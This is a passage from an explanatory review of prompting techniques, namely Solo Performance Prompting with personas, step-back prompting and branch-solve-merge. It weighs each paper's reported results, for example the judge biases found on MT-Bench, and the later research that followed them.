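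SPP's lead on the logic puzzles is much weaker evidence. It beats chain of thought by an average of 2.5 points, or 5 puzzles out of 200. The ranking also depends on whether the prompt includes a system message, which is a bland sentence about helping people find information. With the message, chain of thought scored 69.5% and SPP 66.3%. Without it, SPP scored 70.4% and chain of thought 62.1%.

The result for Codenames is also unstable. With the system message, SPP scored 82.5% against 74.5% for direct prompting, but without it SPP scored 75.5% against 76.3%. One run per setting on 50 games is too little to show a reliable gain. The sampling temperature is given as 1.0 in the preprint and 0.0 in the final version, though the scores are the same. The preprint's stated reason for the setting is reproducibility, which fits 0.0 better.

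Self-Refine barely changed the trivia scores, so asking a model to criticise its draft doesn't by itself explain SPP's results on trivia. On Codenames, Self-Refine lowered the score from 75.2% to 64.6%. Wang and colleagues found that the model tended to replace its first answer even when that answer was good.

### What the personas contribute

To test whether specific personas matter, Wang and colleagues ran a version that limited the participants to "AI Assistant" and "Expert" but kept the content of the two examples. This version's average scores were lower on every task: 72.9% and 75.9% on the two trivia sets, 64.3% on the puzzles and 38.1% on Codenames. They concluded that personas chosen for each task work better than fixed, general ones.

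Some of the published examples fit this. Asked which conductor married one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie*, a Film Expert correctly answered Daniel Barenboim, while the plain Expert answered Simon Rattle.

But the fixed version had another problem, which the paper calls early termination. The model sometimes wrote the Expert's opening remarks and then stopped, as if waiting for a user to reply. These replies contain no final answer, even if the model could have produced one. The paper counts these cases, so the last column of this table estimates how the fixed version scored when it finished, assuming that every unfinished reply scored zero.

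| Task | System message | SPP (%) | Fixed personas (%) | Unfinished replies with fixed personas | Fixed personas, finished replies only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, 5 questions | yes | 80.0 | 66.1 | 18 of 100 | 80.6 |
| Trivia, 5 questions | no | 79.8 | 79.6 | 0 of 100 | 79.6 |
| Trivia, 10 questions | yes | 85.2 | 70.5 | 16 of 100 | 83.9 |
| Trivia, 10 questions | no | 84.2 | 81.3 | 1 of 100 | 82.1 |
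| Logic puzzles | yes | 66.3 | 63.3 | 11 of 200 | 67.0 |
| Logic puzzles | no | 70.4 | 65.3 | 15 of 200 | 70.6 |

After correcting for unfinished replies, the difference between specific and generic personas almost disappears on five-question trivia and the puzzles, and is one or two points on ten-question trivia. The estimate is rough, since the unfinished replies may not have been on typical tasks. The result for five-question trivia without the system message needs no correction, because no reply stopped early. There the two versions differed by 0.2 points, or one question in 500, and both were about 6 points ahead of direct prompting, so a discussion with a persona called "Expert" gave nearly the whole gain.

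The Codenames results are harder to interpret. With the system message, 37 of 50 games ended early and the score fell to 10.1%. Without it, 4 games ended early, and the fixed version scored 66.0% against 75.5% for SPP. Those 4 games can explain only part of that gap.

In another variant, the model wrote a short profile of each persona before the discussion. This variant scored below plain SPP on all the tasks, with and without the system message, though often by less than two points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a specific name such as "Film Expert" may be enough. They also removed the poem from the prompt, leaving only the Game of 24 demonstration with its two participants. SPP still worked well with this one demonstration, but it worked better with both.

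No variant of SPP kept the personas but removed the brainstorming or the criticism. Wang and colleagues write that brainstorming improves the first draft, and the Jay Chou example supports this, but they give no score for SPP without brainstorming.

### Weaker models

SPP did not produce these gains with GPT-3.5-turbo or Meta's Llama2-13b-chat. Wang and colleagues describe cognitive synergy as an emergent ability, meaning one that appears only in stronger models. They compare this to child development, since children usually start to role-play at two or three years old. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar threshold for chain of thought.

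The paper contains most of the evidence for a simpler explanation, which is that Llama 2 failed to follow the format. In the published example, the model listed a Harry Potter Expert, a Music Expert, a History Expert and a Medical Expert, wrote "Start collaboration!" and stopped. Telling it explicitly to simulate the dialogue didn't help. The model picked sensible personas but never produced a discussion, so its score is weak evidence of whether one would have improved its answers.

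GPT-4 also stopped early in 37 of 50 Codenames games when the personas were fixed and the system message was present, so early termination doesn't require a weak model. Chat models learn in training to end their turn and let the user reply. A prompt that calls for several speakers in one turn conflicts with that training, and GPT-4 was better at following such a prompt. Wang and colleagues call strong instruction-following a prerequisite. Because the three models tested come from two companies and differ in size, training and much else, the results can't show whether GPT-4 has an emergent ability to collaborate or is better at following a long example.

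### Does naming an expert add knowledge?

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues say it is unclear how much a persona improves knowledge of a subject, and they call for experiments to measure a persona's effect. Other researchers have since run many such experiments, nearly all with a single persona.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) covers the largest set of personas. Of its 162 roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". The researchers put each role into prompts such as "You are a lawyer" or "You are talking to a lawyer" and gave them, with 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, to nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They then compared the answers with those to the questions alone.

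None of the roles significantly improved accuracy over a prompt without a role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Matching the role to the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, helped compared with a mismatched role, and the effect was statistically significant. But the coefficient was only 0.004, or about 10 questions out of 2,410 if read as a change in accuracy, which is too small to matter much in practice. Telling the model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was.

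Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly when they picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. Picking this way gives a model 162 attempts at a question with four options, and small random changes in its answers would make some of those attempts correct, so the gain doesn't establish that the right expert exists for every question. A useful method would have to pick the role in advance. They trained one classifier to predict a question's subject, which it did with 78.1% accuracy, and another to predict the best role directly. Most selection methods barely beat a random choice of role, and with a Qwen model they did worse.

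Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared a different set of 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" across seven models. Results varied more between personas than between paraphrases for every model and dataset. Personas therefore change a model's output more than ordinary rewording does, but they don't necessarily improve it.

Later tests gave more mixed results. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks, including GSM8K, StrategyQA and 200 BIG-bench logic grid puzzles. In some conditions, another model invented an expert for each question, which resembles the first phase of SPP. With Llama-3.1-70B, moderately specialised experts, such as an expert in ancient history, significantly improved performance on 37% of the tasks and harmed it on none. With Gemma-2-27b, very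 narrow experts harmed performance on 22% of the tasks and improved it on half as many. In most cases, the expert either helped or made no significant difference.

The same study also gave models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, and accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst cases. Because a detail like "Your favorite color is green" can change accuracy that much, a small gain from "You are an expert in biology" is weak evidence that the model has drawn on knowledge of biology.

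A persona may also help with some kinds of task and harm others. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, where a language model scores responses to open-ended requests out of ten, expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories. For an email to a supervisor, a writing persona led the model to add a subject line and specific questions, and the score rose from 7 to 9. On a question about the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, the model correctly answered 35/36 without a persona but gave a wrong answer with a maths persona.

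Hu and colleagues suggest that personas strengthen skills models learn from instruction training, such as tone and format, but may interfere with the recall of facts. In models trained on the output of a reasoning model, almost any persona raised scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the subject. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to the extra text in the prompt, not to expertise. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 expert roles. Roles helped most with requests for advice and in medicine and psychology, while answers without a role were better for explaining concepts in finance, law, science and technology.

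### From one persona to a discussion

These tests are evidence against the idea that a label such as "Jay Chou Fan" lets the model recall facts it otherwise couldn't. A better style can't explain SPP's trivia results either, since the program only searches for the answers. Together with the fixed-persona scores, this makes it unlikely that the experts' names are the main reason for SPP's results.

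Tests of single personas can't show that a staged discussion is useless. Zheng and colleagues gave the model one role for each question, with no brainstorming, draft or criticism, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that single-persona tests leave out interaction between personas. The SPP paper also used tasks with many requirements, where a list of participants could act as a checklist. If the model names a music expert, a sports expert and a historian, it's likely to write a line for each, and so to answer each question before starting the story. A multiple-choice question has only one thing to answer, so it doesn't benefit from a checklist.

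Later researchers have used staged discussions for training as well. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model simulate a group of thinkers with distinct personas, to produce examples of conversation-like reasoning.

Wang and colleagues didn't test a prompt that would isolate the effect of the personas. Such a prompt could keep SPP's two examples and its order of work, but have a single assistant list the facts, write a draft and check it against each requirement. If it scored as well as SPP on ten-question trivia, the personas would be unnecessary.

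## Step-back prompting, October 2023

Step-back prompting puts useful knowledge on the page before the model answers, as the brainstorming in SPP does, but without any characters. The model first turns to a more general question than the one the user asked. It then answers the original question with the help of what it has recalled or what a search has found. Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Take a Step Back*, proposed the method at Google DeepMind. (Their lead author, Huaixiu Steven Zheng, is not the Zheng of the persona tests.)

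They define a step-back question as a question derived from the original one at a higher level of abstraction. The method has two stages:

1. Abstraction: the model asks the step-back question and gathers facts that answer it, from its own memory or from documents.
2. Reasoning: the model answers the original question with those facts in its prompt.

### Two worked examples

A question from MMLU's high-school physics set asks what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas if its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold. The step-back question asks for the physics principles behind the problem. The model recalls the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is temperature. In the second stage, it puts in the new values:

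P_new = nR(2T) / (8V) = (2/8) × nRT/V = P/4

The pressure falls to a quarter, which is correct.

With direct prompting, PaLM-2L, the Google model used in most of the experiments, answered that the pressure falls by a factor of 16 and stated the law only after this wrong answer. In the paper's other two published successes in physics, on flow through a pipe and on capacitors, the direct reply also opened with a wrong answer and then gave a relevant principle or formula. In these cases the model could already produce the principle, and step-back prompting put it before the answer, where it could affect the result. Wei and colleagues had found that reasoning written after the answer doesn't help.

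The second example comes from TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. The question is which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954. Few documents are likely to mention those months. The step-back question is about her education history, which any short biography would include. Leopold, a botanist, completed a doctorate at Yale in 1955, so she was at Yale in the autumn of 1954. The model only has to compare dates, instead of recalling a fact about those four months.

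### How abstraction differs from decomposition

Zheng and colleagues explain the difference between decomposition and abstraction with the question of which employer Steve Jobs worked for in 1990. Decomposition would split this one question into several: what he was doing in 1990, whether he had a job, and if so, who his employer was. Abstraction would replace it with a broader question about his employment history. The same broader question would work equally well for 2000 or any other year, so many specific questions can share one abstract question.

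The paper's demonstrations don't always keep to this distinction. One question from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions chain several facts together, asks when the studio that distributed *The Game* ceased to exist. Its step-back question asks which studio distributed *The Game*. This is the first of two sub-questions, as in least-to-most prompting, and is no more general than the original. One of the demonstrations for StrategyQA, about whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal, repeats the original question as its step-back question. The results on these two datasets therefore reflect a mixture of abstraction and decomposition.

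### The prompts and their single demonstration

For physics and chemistry, the method takes two calls. The first prompt describes the model as an expert in the subject and instructs it to name the concepts and principles needed for the problem. The second contains the question, the extracted principles and the instruction "Solve the problem step by step by following the principles." Because the second call is itself a chain-of-thought prompt, measuring what the principles add requires a comparison with chain of thought, not only with direct prompting.

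The templates have room for five demonstrations, but Zheng and colleagues used one because they found that adding more did not improve results. In the physics demonstration, the question is how a net charge is distributed on a spherical conductor. The principle is Coulomb's law, under which like charges repel each other with a force that falls with the square of the distance. (The formula in the demonstration omits the square, although the sentence before it includes it.) In the worked answer, the charges push each other to the surface, where other charged objects nearby can shift them around, so the chosen option is the one with both of these features.

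For factual questions, the first prompt instructs the model to "step back and paraphrase a question to a more generic step-back question". The TimeQA demonstrations do little more than remove the dates. For example, "Who was the spouse of Anna Karina from 1968 to 1974?" becomes "Who were the spouses of Anna Karina?"

### Results in science and arithmetic

Zheng and colleagues tested three models on the physics and chemistry questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. "Take a deep breath" is short for a sentence that also asks the model to work step by step. Earlier research had optimised that sentence for GSM8K.

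| Method | PaLM-2L, physics | PaLM-2L, chemistry | GPT-4, physics | GPT-4, chemistry | Llama 2 70B, physics | Llama 2 70B, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 66.4 | 70.9 | 69.4 | 80.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 |
| Direct, one example | 64.0 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 80.5 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 65.0 | 75.3 | 82.9 | 85.3 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| Chain of thought, one example | 61.5 | 76.6 | 79.3 | 82.8 | 59.6 | 68.1 |
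| "Take a deep breath" | 65.7 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 81.5 | 60.4 | 63.6 |
| Step-back | 73.2 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 64.8 | 66.7 |

PaLM-2L gained the most from step-back prompting over zero-shot chain of thought, scoring 8.2 points higher in physics and 6.5 higher in chemistry. Its gains over direct prompting were 6.8 points in physics and 10.9 in chemistry. Chain of thought did not improve its physics score, so the instruction to work step by step can't explain the physics gain. Stating the principle first seems to have helped.

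With GPT-4, "Let's think step by step" raised the physics score by 13.5 points in a single reasoning call. Step-back prompting scored only 1.6 points higher than this prompt in physics and 0.3 points higher in chemistry, a difference of about two of the 151 physics questions and less than one of the 203 chemistry questions. With Llama 2, step-back prompting was the best method in physics, but chain-of-thought prompting with one worked example beat it in chemistry.

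The first version of the paper, from October 2023, compared PaLM-2L using step-back prompting with GPT-4 using only direct prompting, and PaLM-2L scored higher. In the revised version of March 2024, GPT-4 received the same prompts as PaLM-2L and outperformed it.

On GSM8K, PaLM-2L scored 84.3% with step-back prompting, 84.4% with zero-shot chain of thought and 84.5% with direct prompting with one example. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the principles of grade-school arithmetic are too simple to be worth recalling first. Knowing that a problem involves addition and subtraction isn't enough to work out which numbers to add. The test also left out the separate first stage. Its demonstration combines principles and solution by labelling each step "Addition" or "Subtraction", so the prompt was closer to an ordinary chain of thought than the physics prompts were.

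### Errors corrected and errors introduced

In physics, Zheng and colleagues report that step-back prompting corrected "20.5% errors from the baseline" and introduced 11.9%. These figures are consistent with percentages of all 151 questions, with 31 answers changing from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. If they were percentages of the baseline's wrong and right answers, the method would have fixed about 10 answers and broken about 12, and the score would have fallen instead of rising.

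On this reading, the method corrected about 60% of PaLM-2L's wrong answers but made nearly a fifth of its correct answers wrong. The net gain is 13 questions, or 8.6 percentage points, somewhat more than the five-run average in the table. If the method were equally likely to correct an answer or make it wrong, a split at least as uneven as 31 corrected to 18 made wrong would occur about 9% of the time. The physics result for PaLM-2L is therefore not conclusive by itself, though the larger gain in chemistry supports it.

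They also read the roughly 40 answers that were still wrong and sorted the errors by type. More than 90% of the errors occurred in the reasoning stage, mostly from faulty logic or mathematics. In one problem, an astronaut who weighs 800 newtons on Earth lands on a planet with twice the Earth's mass and twice its radius. The model generated the principle that gravity is proportional to mass divided by the square of the radius. That gives 2/2², or half the weight, but the model lost a factor of two and answered 800 newtons instead of 400. GPT-3's mistake with the order of operations was the same kind of error.

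Errors in the principles were rare. In one case, the model had to identify which charges two spheres could have after touching, if they started with +5e and −6e, where e is the smallest unit of charge in the problem. It stated that the total charge stays the same but not that charge comes in whole units, so it accepted +1.5e and −2.5e as well as the correct pair, +3e and −4e. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models easily learn abstraction from an example and that reasoning remains the bottleneck.

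### Searching with the step-back question

For factual questions, the method uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the passage it finds to the prompt. Ordinary RAG searches with the user's question, but the step-back version uses the step-back question. A search for Leopold's education history can find a biography that a search for the school she attended in four particular months might miss.

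The paper lists results for "Step-Back" and "Step-Back + RAG". According to its appendix, the final prompt for "Step-Back + RAG" contains one passage retrieved with the original question and another retrieved with the step-back question, with an instruction to use them if they are relevant and ignore them otherwise. The paper never states what "Step-Back" alone retrieves, but it is probably only the passage for the step-back question, since the main text describes that search as part of the method. The TimeQA score also makes it unlikely that the model was working from memory.

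All the scores in this table are for PaLM-2L, in percent:

| Method | Search query | TimeQA | TimeQA, easy half | TimeQA, hard half | SituatedQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | none | 41.5 | 42.6 | 40.4 | 54.3 | 35.5 | 82.8 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | none | 40.8 | 41.8 | 39.8 | 56.4 | 38.7 | 83.6 |
| Ordinary RAG | original question | 57.4 | 67.8 | 46.8 | 59.3 | 39.6 | 84.2 |
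| Step-Back | step-back question (probably) | 66.0 | 70.4 | 61.6 | 57.5 | 42.6 | 82.7 |
| Step-Back + RAG | both | 68.7 | 75.2 | 62.3 | 61.0 | 42.8 | 86.4 |

The paper's abstract reports a 27-point gain on TimeQA, from 41.5% to 68.7%. Ordinary retrieval accounts for 16 of those points, and the step-back question for the other 11. Those 11 points, about 590 of the 5,226 questions, are still a large effect and the best evidence for the method.

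On the hard half of TimeQA, the gain came mostly from changing the search query. Searching with the step-back question instead of the original question raised accuracy from 46.8% to 61.6%, if the "Step-Back" row means what it seems to. Adding the passage retrieved with the original question raised accuracy by less than one more point. On the easy half, the original question already worked well as a query, and using both passages worked better than using either alone.

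The evidence from the other datasets is weaker. On SituatedQA, whose questions depend on a date or place, the step-back question alone did worse than ordinary retrieval. On MuSiQue, the full method led ordinary retrieval by 3.2 points, but scores varied by two to three points from run to run. On StrategyQA, the lead was about five questions out of 229.

PaLM-2L also graded the free-form answers, serving as an LLM judge (a language model that scores model outputs). It compared each answer with the expected one and classified whether they were equivalent. One example in its prompt showed that "George Washington" does not match "Washington State". When Zheng and colleagues graded 100 answers by hand, the judge's grades matched theirs on 97 to 99 of them in four trials. A model might favour its own work when judging quality, but comparing an answer with a known one leaves less room for that bias.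 Grading errors of 1% to 3% are too small to explain the TimeQA gain, but they are about as large as some of the smaller differences in the two tables.

The step-back question rarely caused the errors that remained on TimeQA. In 45% of them the search failed to find the right information, and in more than half the model had a relevant passage but reasoned badly from it. The paper also reports that the full method fixed 39.9% of the baseline's wrong predictions on TimeQA and introduced 5.6% errors. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table, which shows a gain of 27 points. The gain would be 34 points if they were shares of all questions, and 21 if they were shares of the baseline's wrong and right answers respectively.

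### When abstraction cannot help

Zheng and colleagues write that stepping back does not help with questions whose answers are readily available, such as who was president of the United States in 2000, or with questions that already ask for a basic principle, such as what the speed of light is.

A step-back question can also be harder than the original. One of the SituatedQA demonstrations turns a question about the biggest hotel in Las Vegas in November 1993 into one about the size of the hotels there, which requires a whole list instead of one fact. The prompt has no step for deciding whether to step back. Some of the same researchers later proposed Self-Discover, in which the model chooses among several ways of reasoning.

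### Step-back queries in later retrieval research

Later researchers mostly treated the step-back question as one part of a larger search system. *Say Less, Mean More* (2025) starts repeated searches from step-back questions, on the hypothesis that they bring in more varied evidence. In one example, the claim is that Alex Sink, as a bank president, cut thousands of jobs in Florida while taking over $8 million in pay, and the step-back question is what actions Sink took as bank president. *RAISE* (2025) includes a comparison method that combines abstraction with decomposition. The method splits a science problem into sub-questions, has the model state a principle for each, and searches with that principle.

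The Alex Sink example also has a weakness as a search query, because it leaves out the jobs and the pay, the details to check. Two studies of related techniques suggest keeping the original question in the search. *TEMPO* (2026), a benchmark of questions that involve time, found that individual reasoning steps were too unspecific to use as queries without the original question. In *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), adding the user's last message to a rewritten query improved every measure, though by 0.014 at most. Neither result concerns step-back questions, but these remove details on purpose, so they also risk being too unspecific. On TimeQA, searching with both the original and step-back questions worked best.

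Researchers disagree somewhat about which questions benefit. *A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2024) rates abstraction as having limited use when documents state the answer outright, and recommends it mainly for questions that require inference across several sources. But in the original experiments, the largest gain was on TimeQA, where one good biography is often enough to answer the question, and the gain on the multi-source questions of MuSiQue was small. The survey's ratings are recommendations for practitioners, not measurements, so the experiments deserve more weight here.

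The gain on TimeQA may also shrink in a modern search system. *RAGSmith* (Kartal, Kose and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic search over 46,080 possible RAG systems, with step-back prompting as one of the options. The best systems beat a basic one by an average of only 3.8%, and the best way to expand the query depended on the subject. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) tested 450 configurations and found that improvements to retrieval often overlap. Based on their separate results, three techniques, none of them step-back prompting, should together have improved retrieval by 47%, but they improved it by 17%.

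Levy and colleagues also found that techniques for changing the query, including step-back prompting, mattered more for faithfulness (the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support) than for finding the right documents. This result covers the whole group of techniques, so it doesn't show how much step-back questions contribute.

Some newer systems apply abstraction selectively. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes UniRAG, which chooses whether to leave each query unchanged, paraphrase it, expand it or make it more abstract. Such a system could search for Leopold's education history but leave a question about the speed of light unchanged.

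## Branch-solve-merge, October 2023

Branch-solve-merge (BSM) splits a task into parts, has a model work on each part in a separate call, and combines the results. Unlike step-back prompting, which is for questions with one right answer, BSM is for tasks with several requirements. *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested it on two such tasks, judging which of two answers is better and writing a story that must contain ten given words.

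### A program with three modules

BSM is a small program that uses a language model through three modules, each with its own prompt:

1. Branch writes a list of sub-tasks for the task x.
2. Solve works on one sub-task at a time, without the other sub-tasks or their solutions in its prompt.
3. Merge combines the solutions into one output.

In symbols:

branch(x) → x₁, …, x_k
solve(xᵢ) → yᵢ, for each i from 1 to k
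merge(y₁, …, y_k) → y

The number of sub-tasks, k, is called the branching factor. The model chooses the sub-tasks itself, and the prompts contain no worked examples. Unlike the subproblems in least-to-most prompting, the sub-tasks don't build on one another, so a program could run them all at the same time.

Saha and colleagues point out that self-consistency is a special case of this program. Branch returns k copies of the original problem, solve samples a solution to each, and merge takes a majority vote. Comparing the two methods at the same k therefore tests whether k different sub-tasks are more useful than k attempts at the same task.

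### Judging two answers about Hawaii

In the paper's main example, a user has asked for a piece of writing about a trip to Hawaii, and the judge, LLaMA-2-70B-chat, has to choose between answers A and B or declare a tie.

1. The branch prompt contains the question but neither answer, and asks for up to five criteria with a short description of each. The model lists relevance, clarity and others. Its description of relevance mentions must-see attractions in Hawaii.
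2. For each criterion, a new call contains the question, both answers and that criterion alone. The model gives each answer a score from 1 to 5.
3. The program adds up the scores. If A got 4, 3, 4, 3 and 3, and B got 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3, B would win by 19 to 17.
4. The program runs again with the answers in the opposite order. If the same answer wins both times, that is the final verdict. Otherwise the verdict is a tie.

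In the example, B wins. The model writes the criteria before it receives the answers, so it can't tailor the criteria to one of them. The same branch prompt works for other subjects. For coding questions, the model proposed criteria such as correctness and efficiency.

Saha and colleagues also built a version in which the model generates the verdict from the scores and explanations. All their published judging results come from summing the scores, so merging involved no model call. With five criteria, the published program still makes 12 calls per verdict, compared with two for direct prompting in both orders.

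### Position, length and self-enhancement bias

The second run is there because LLM judges have known biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that introduced MT-Bench, described three of them:

- Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. When GPT-3.5 wrote two similar answers to each question, most judges favoured the one that came first.
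- Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no better.
- Self-enhancement bias is a tendency to favour the judge's own answers. The study had too little data to tell whether the judges had this bias.

Later language-model judges still show position bias, length bias and self-preference. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. The figure was 31.1% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, 83.2% for GPT-5 and 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and human annotators did in 60.2%. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family, the judge favoured that model by 5 to 11 points.

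Saha and colleagues used three measures. Agreement, from 0 to 1, is the share of human verdicts that match the judge's. Position bias is the percentage of pairs for which the judge's verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. Among pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, length bias is the percentage where the judge did not.

Every method in the comparison returned a tie when its two verdicts disagreed, and a tie matches a human verdict only if the person also called a tie. A judge with strong position bias therefore returns many ties and has low agreement with humans. A tie also counts as length bias under the definition above, so making a judge more consistent can improve all three scores.

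### Results on writing questions

MT-Bench has eight categories of ten questions, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered every question, which gives 15 pairs of answers per question and 300 pairs per category. These are the results for the writing category with LLaMA-2-70B-chat as the judge:

| Method | Agreement | Position bias (%) | Length bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, choosing an answer | 0.43 | 51.7 | 54.9 |
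| Direct prompting, scoring both answers | 0.45 | 30.0 | 48.9 |
| Plan-and-solve | 0.43 | 43.0 | 54.1 |
| Self-consistency | 0.52 | 35.7 | 48.1 |
| BSM | 0.55 | 17.3 | 39.1 |

The comparison with plan-and-solve is the best evidence for separate calls. Both methods have the model write criteria first, but plan-and-solve then applies them all in one call. Plan-and-solve did no better than direct prompting, while BSM gained 12 points.

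BSM leads self-consistency by only 3 points of agreement, which could easily be chance with 300 pairs drawn from ten questions. The difference in position bias, 17.3% against 35.7%, is much larger.

Part of the drop in position bias does not come from using criteria. Asking for two scores instead of a choice cut the bias from 51.7% to 30.0%, which is nearly two-thirds of the total improvement. Adding up several scores may explain some of the rest, because their random errors partly cancel out. In a test on 100 pairs, raising the maximum number of criteria from two to five lowered position bias from 22% to 12%, but agreement stayed between 0.50 and 0.53. The self-consistency baseline took a vote among verdicts instead of adding up scores, so it can't rule out this explanation. A better control would add up five overall scores for each answer.

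BSM helped most with follow-up questions, where the judge has to take the earlier question into account. Agreement rose from 0.34 to 0.50 on these, and from 0.53 to 0.60 on first questions.

The gain also depends on how one counts the human votes. The main results count each vote separately and show a gain of 12 points for LLaMA-2-70B-chat. When Saha and colleagues used the majority vote for each pair, branch-solve-merge raised the model's agreement with humans from 0.48 to 0.53, a gain of 5 points.

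With GPT-4 as the judge, agreement on the writing questions rose from 0.59 to 0.62, and position bias hardly changed, from 17.33% to 17.00%. GPT-4 had far less position bias to remove than LLaMA-2-70B-chat, which needed BSM to reach the level GPT-4 had with direct prompting. (The position and length biases of LLaMA-2-70B-chat with BSM and GPT-4 with direct prompting are identical to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error in the paper.) But a weaker judge doesn't always gain more. Agreement for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model rose only from 0.39 to 0.41.

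Saha and colleagues examined self-enhancement bias using the pairs in which GPT-4 had written one of the answers. GPT-4's agreement with people on these pairs rose from 0.51 to 0.54. They acknowledge that this shows GPT-4 judged its own answers better, but not necessarily that it was less biased towards them.

### The headline figures

The paper's abstract reports that BSM improved agreement "by up to 26%" and reduced length and position biases "by up to 50%". Both figures come from the STEM category (science and engineering) with LLaMA-2-70B-chat:

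| Category | Agreement, direct | Agreement, BSM | Agreement, GPT-4 direct | Position bias, direct (%) | Position bias, BSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 59.3 | 10.3 |
| Humanities | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Extraction | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 70.7 | 31.3 |
| Coding | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 52.3 | 25.7 |
| Writing | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 51.7 | 17.3 |
| Maths | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 45.7 | 17.7 |
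| Reasoning | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 38.0 | 20.3 |
| Roleplay | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 29.7 | 11.0 |

Agreement in STEM rose by 26 percentage points and position bias fell by 49. Agreement improved in all eight categories, by about 14 points on average. The 50% figure applies only to position bias; length bias fell by at most 16 points in any category.

According to the abstract, LLaMA-2 with BSM also matches or outperforms GPT-4 "on most domains". On agreement, it matched GPT-4 in STEM and coding, beat it in maths and trailed it in the other five categories. GPT-4 used direct prompting in this comparison.

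In coding, reasoning and maths, the judge's prompt included a reference answer written by GPT-4, both with and without BSM. When Saha and colleagues left out the reference answer on 100 reasoning pairs, BSM raised agreement only from 0.46 to 0.48. On the full set with the reference, it raised agreement from 0.47 to 0.57. Splitting a judgment into criteria doesn't help much if the judge can't identify which answer is correct.

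### Stories with ten required words

The other task was to write a short story containing ten given concepts, such as everyday nouns and verbs. The branch prompt asks the model to choose a topic and divide the concepts into two groups. The model then writes a story on that topic for each group, in two separate calls. In this task, the merge is also a model call, which combines the two stories into one paragraph.

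Saha and colleagues ran 100 sets of concepts. A concept counted as present if any form of the word appeared.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B: all ten present (% of stories) | LLaMA-2-7B: concepts missing (%) | LLaMA-2-70B: all ten present (% of stories) | LLaMA-2-70B: concepts missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 15 | 17.3 | 22 | 27.2 |
| Plan-and-solve | 13 | 18.0 | 21 | 26.6 |
| Self-consistency | 19 | 16.6 | 24 | 20.1 |
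| BSM | 23 | 15.5 | 28 | 14.7 |

For self-consistency, the model wrote several stories and then, in place of a vote, picked the one that seemed to meet the most constraints.

With the larger model, BSM reduced the average number of missing concepts per story from 2.7 to 1.5, which is the 12% improvement in the abstract. The number of complete stories rose only from 22 to 28, a difference that could be due to chance, and 72 stories still lacked at least one concept.

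In 60 of the 72 incomplete stories, the model left out a concept while writing one of the two shorter stories. In the other 12, it dropped one while merging them. Splitting the groups of concepts again might help, but Saha and colleagues didn't try this because of the extra model calls it would require.

GPT-4 also compared the BSM stories with those from direct prompting and preferred the BSM story 93% of the time. Each comparison was run in both orders, and a preference counted only if the two verdicts agreed, so position bias can't explain the result. Length might explain it, because a story made from two others is likely to be longer, and in the paper's tests on writing questions GPT-4 failed to prefer the shorter answer in 39% of the cases where people did. GPT-4's agreement with people on those questions was also only 0.59. The 93% is good evidence that GPT-4 prefers these stories,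 but a human comparison would be needed to show that readers do.

### Sub-tasks that depend on one another

BSM works best when the parts of a task are independent. The two half-stories share a topic, but neither prompt contains the other story, so one might be set in winter and the other in summer. The merge would then have to fix the mismatch without losing any concepts.

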